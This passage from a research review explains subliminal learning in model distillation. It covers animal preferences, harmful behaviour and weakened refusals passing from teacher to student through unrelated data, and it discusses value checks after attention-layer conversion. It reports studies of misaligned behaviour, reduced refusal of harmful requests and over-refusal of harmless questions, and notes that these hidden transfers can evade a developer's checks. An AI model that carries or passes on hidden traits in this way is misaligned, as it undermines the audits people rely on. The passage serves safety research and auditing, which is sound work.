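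The strength of the effect also depends on details of training. Nief and colleagues trained their Qwen students with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the student named them in 50.4% of its answers when the set of added weights was medium-sized, 1.0% when it was very small, and 10.3% when it was very large. The 50.4% figure is the best result from many settings, not a typical rate. A preference for dolphins did not pass to the student at any size.

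The system prompt mattered just as much. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. When the test omitted that prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%. A developer who tests a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an unwanted preference almost entirely.

Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. That claim seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with the simplest standard method.

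### Why unrelated outputs can teach

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how a shared starting point makes this possible. It assumes that the teacher and student begin with identical weights, that the teacher takes one small training step of any kind, and that the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. Then, to a first approximation, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's.

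Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how much each matched output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs shift by *J*Δ, and the student's step towards them is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. If the matched outputs changed at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show why the shared start matters. If the student begins with different weights, its outputs respond to them differently, so the expression contains two different matrices and is no longer a square. The student can then match the outputs by moving in an unrelated direction.

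A student trained to match its teacher's outputs may pick up only a small part of what the teacher learned, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose that learning to love owls raises the teacher's first weight by 1 but doesn't change the second, and that the model's output on number lists is the first weight plus twice the second. The teacher's output then rises by 1. The student can match it with the smallest change to its weights by raising the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.4. It now agrees with the teacher on every number list, but it has only a fifth of the change that made the teacher love owls, plus a change to the second weight that the teacher never made. If the output depended only on the second weight, the teacher's output would not change, and the student would learn nothing about owls.

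The theorem covers only the student's first step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens in later steps, using another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The teacher network learned to recognize handwritten digits and also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. Although it had never seen a digit, it then recognized 55% of the digits it was shown, on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

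The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, which is good evidence that the component caused the learning. The altered students still matched the three extra outputs about as closely as before, so a developer could not have told from the distillation loss alone which students had learned to read digits.

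### When teacher and student start from different weights

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between language models with unrelated starting weights, which fits the theorem. Tang and colleagues searched more widely, varying the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture. For their experiments with number lists, the table shows how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much the preference typically rose in the students that did.

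| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
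| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but having one makes a large difference. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student model worse at predicting text, so ordinary distillation might pass on less.

In on-policy distillation, preferences passed between different models much more easily. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs, although Tang and colleagues had removed prompts and answers that mentioned bears. But the student still learned from the teacher's probabilities, which were raised for "bear" in many places where the word did not appear. In one test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller model to a larger one once the researchers excluded animal names from the loss.

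*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. A student needs the same starting weights as its teacher to pick up a signal that depends on the network's internal layers. But if the signal lies in how the model relates words in its output, a student with different starting weights can pick it up, because different models can share those relationships. So a developer can't rule out hidden transfer just by choosing a teacher from another model family.

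### A few telling words and a shared direction

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the points in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next words or numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), training only on these points preserves the transfer, while leaving them out weakens it. The same paper measured how much more likely each part of an answer became when the teacher had a bias. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in answers from an owl-loving teacher and 71% in answers from a malicious one.

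*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how such traces could change a student's answers to other questions. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, much as steering does. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its own activations shifted in a similar direction.

Blank and colleagues then tested whether the direction caused the preference. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. The rest may depend on other changes.

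The direction also helps predict which traits students will acquire. Steering could not make Qwen prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to favour bears using documents that ended with statements of that preference. When the statements came at the start instead, the teachers were about as fond of bears, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Two teachers can therefore score equally well on a test of values but pass those values on to their students to different degrees.

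### Misconduct passed on through harmless questions

Askin and colleagues tested a trait closer to values than a favourite animal. They trained teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each student started as the original, well-behaved model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the training text, a filter removed harmful answers. Another model scored the students' answers for safety, truthfulness and helpfulness. The scores are averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

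| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after harmless questions on many topics | Misaligned answers after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching full probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. The filter may have missed subtly bad advice in answers to the harmless questions. The results from maths problems are better evidence that misconduct can pass unseen, because a maths solution has little room for bad advice. Because all three qualities share a single score, we can't tell how much of the change was in honesty.

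In another experiment, Askin and colleagues varied the teacher and the model that wrote the training text separately, and found that changing the teacher affected students far more. When the teacher had been corrupted on medical tutoring, students averaged 52.8% or 51.7% misaligned answers, depending on which of two corrupted models had written the text. When the teacher had been corrupted on summarizing sports news, they averaged 12.8% or 16.4%.

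Good behavior can transfer in the same way. When misaligned students learned from a well-behaved teacher, their misconduct fell almost to the original model's level. Correcting misaligned students worked better than corrupting good ones, perhaps because the models had extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

### Refusals in the teacher and the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, counted how many of 100 harmful requests a teacher and its student carried out. They steered some teachers to refuse less often, then trained every student only on answers to harmless requests.

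| Model | Ordinary teacher | Its student | Strongly steered teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2 | 97 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 92 | 60 |

For Qwen, steering made the teacher carry out 88 more requests. The steered teacher's student carried out 54 more than the ordinary teacher's student, so by this measure about 61% of the fault passed on. The Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of the steered teacher's outputs were garbled.

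The students in the ordinary pairs already had safety training, so they may have kept their own refusals. This could explain why refusals seemed to pass from teacher to student almost perfectly. To show that a teacher passes on refusals, researchers need a student that lacks them at the start, as in the experiments where a good teacher repaired a misaligned student.

Students can also lose refusals they already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger safety-trained models into smaller ones using 15,000 harmless instructions. Half the training loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from reference answers. Before distillation, the small Gemma model complied with 16% of the harmful requests in one test. Afterwards it complied with 51% if the training prompts included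 the markers that separate turns in a chat, and with 19% if they did not.

The teacher probably didn't cause this loss, because training on the reference answers alone raised the rate to 53%. But its guidance didn't prevent the loss either. The instructions were harmless, so the teacher had few chances to show a refusal, and the student could match it well and still lose the ability to refuse.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the format of the student's prompts, but their figures for Gemma suggest that the combination of the student's and teacher's formats matters more. The rate was 18% when only the student's prompts had the chat markers, 17% when only the teacher's did, and 51% when both did.

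Other studies have examined student models that learned from a stronger model to write out their reasoning. Most compare the student with an ordinary chat model or with its own earlier version, not with its teacher, and the students do better on some measures and worse on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary chat models, but leaked private information less often. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), distilled models were 2.17% less accurate than their undistilled versions at identifying risky content, but they gave fewer harmful responses.

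Comparisons with the teacher also show that some traits do not transfer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found a gap in safety between students and the teachers whose safety reasoning they had learned to imitate. A more capable teacher did not always produce a proportionally safer student. The paper traces some of the students' unsafe answers to the models they had been before distillation.

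A student may also be better off without one of its teacher's habits. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The method was designed to pass on only the teacher's safety, and the student did not become overcautious. A developer therefore can't judge a student by how closely it resembles its teacher overall.

### Replacing attention layers

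Architecture conversion uses distillation to install a different kind of component. To process a word, an attention layer compares it with every earlier word and takes a weighted average of what they contain. A text of 1,000 words requires about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 words about 50 million. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running memory, *S*, which it updates at each word:

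*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + *φ*(*k*ₙ)*v*ₙᵀ

Here *v*ₙ is the information from word *n*, *k*ₙ is a label for finding it again, and *φ* is a function that prepares the label for storage. The layer reads the memory using a similar label for the current word. The memory stays the same size however long the text becomes, so ten times as many words take only about ten times as much computation. But everything has to fit into that memory, and information from later words can interfere with information from earlier ones. Mamba, a recurrent layer that many conversions use, also adjusts at each word how much of the old memory to keep.

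Once each new layer has learned to imitate the attention layer it replaces, the developer trains the whole model to match the original's predictions, so that the other layers can adjust to any remaining errors.

Later work followed two methods from 2024. MOHAWK trained the new model to match the original, first in how its layers combine information from different words, then in the layers' outputs, and then in the whole model's predictions. "The Mamba in the Llama" used the original's attention weights to set up the new layers, and reports chat scores comparable to the original's with a quarter of the attention layers kept.

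More recent work tries to make the change less abrupt. *Attention to Mamba* notes that direct distillation from a Transformer to Mamba has often failed to preserve the teacher's performance. Its method first converts ordinary attention to linear attention, then starts the Mamba layers from the resulting weights and trains the whole model again on web text. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) reports that performance collapsed when a Transformer's attention was inserted directly into Mamba. Its method adds a small network that translates between the two.

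Good scores on tests of ability don't show that a conversion has preserved values. A converted model could solve the same maths problems as the original and still refuse fewer harmful requests. The distilled Gemma model got better at following instructions but refused fewer harmful requests.

A converted model usually keeps most of the original's weights, which should help it reproduce behaviour that the training text does not cover. But the new layers have no exact counterpart in the original, so the theorem about identical starting weights does not apply, and some behaviour may change.

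Developers need a control to find out whether the new layers have changed a model's values, because the extra training could also change those values. They could give an unconverted copy of the model the same training, then test the original, the converted model and the retrained copy on the same moral choices and harmful requests. Suppose the original refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, the converted model 80 and the retrained copy 82. The training, rather than the new layers, would then explain most of the drop in refusals.

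The tests should include long conversations, where a fixed-size memory is most likely to lose information. A converted model might follow an instruction to be honest when it appears just before the question, but not when 50 pages of text separate them. The developer would then need to check whether the model could still recall the instruction, because a model that has lost an instruction may behave just like one that recalls it but no longer gives it weight.
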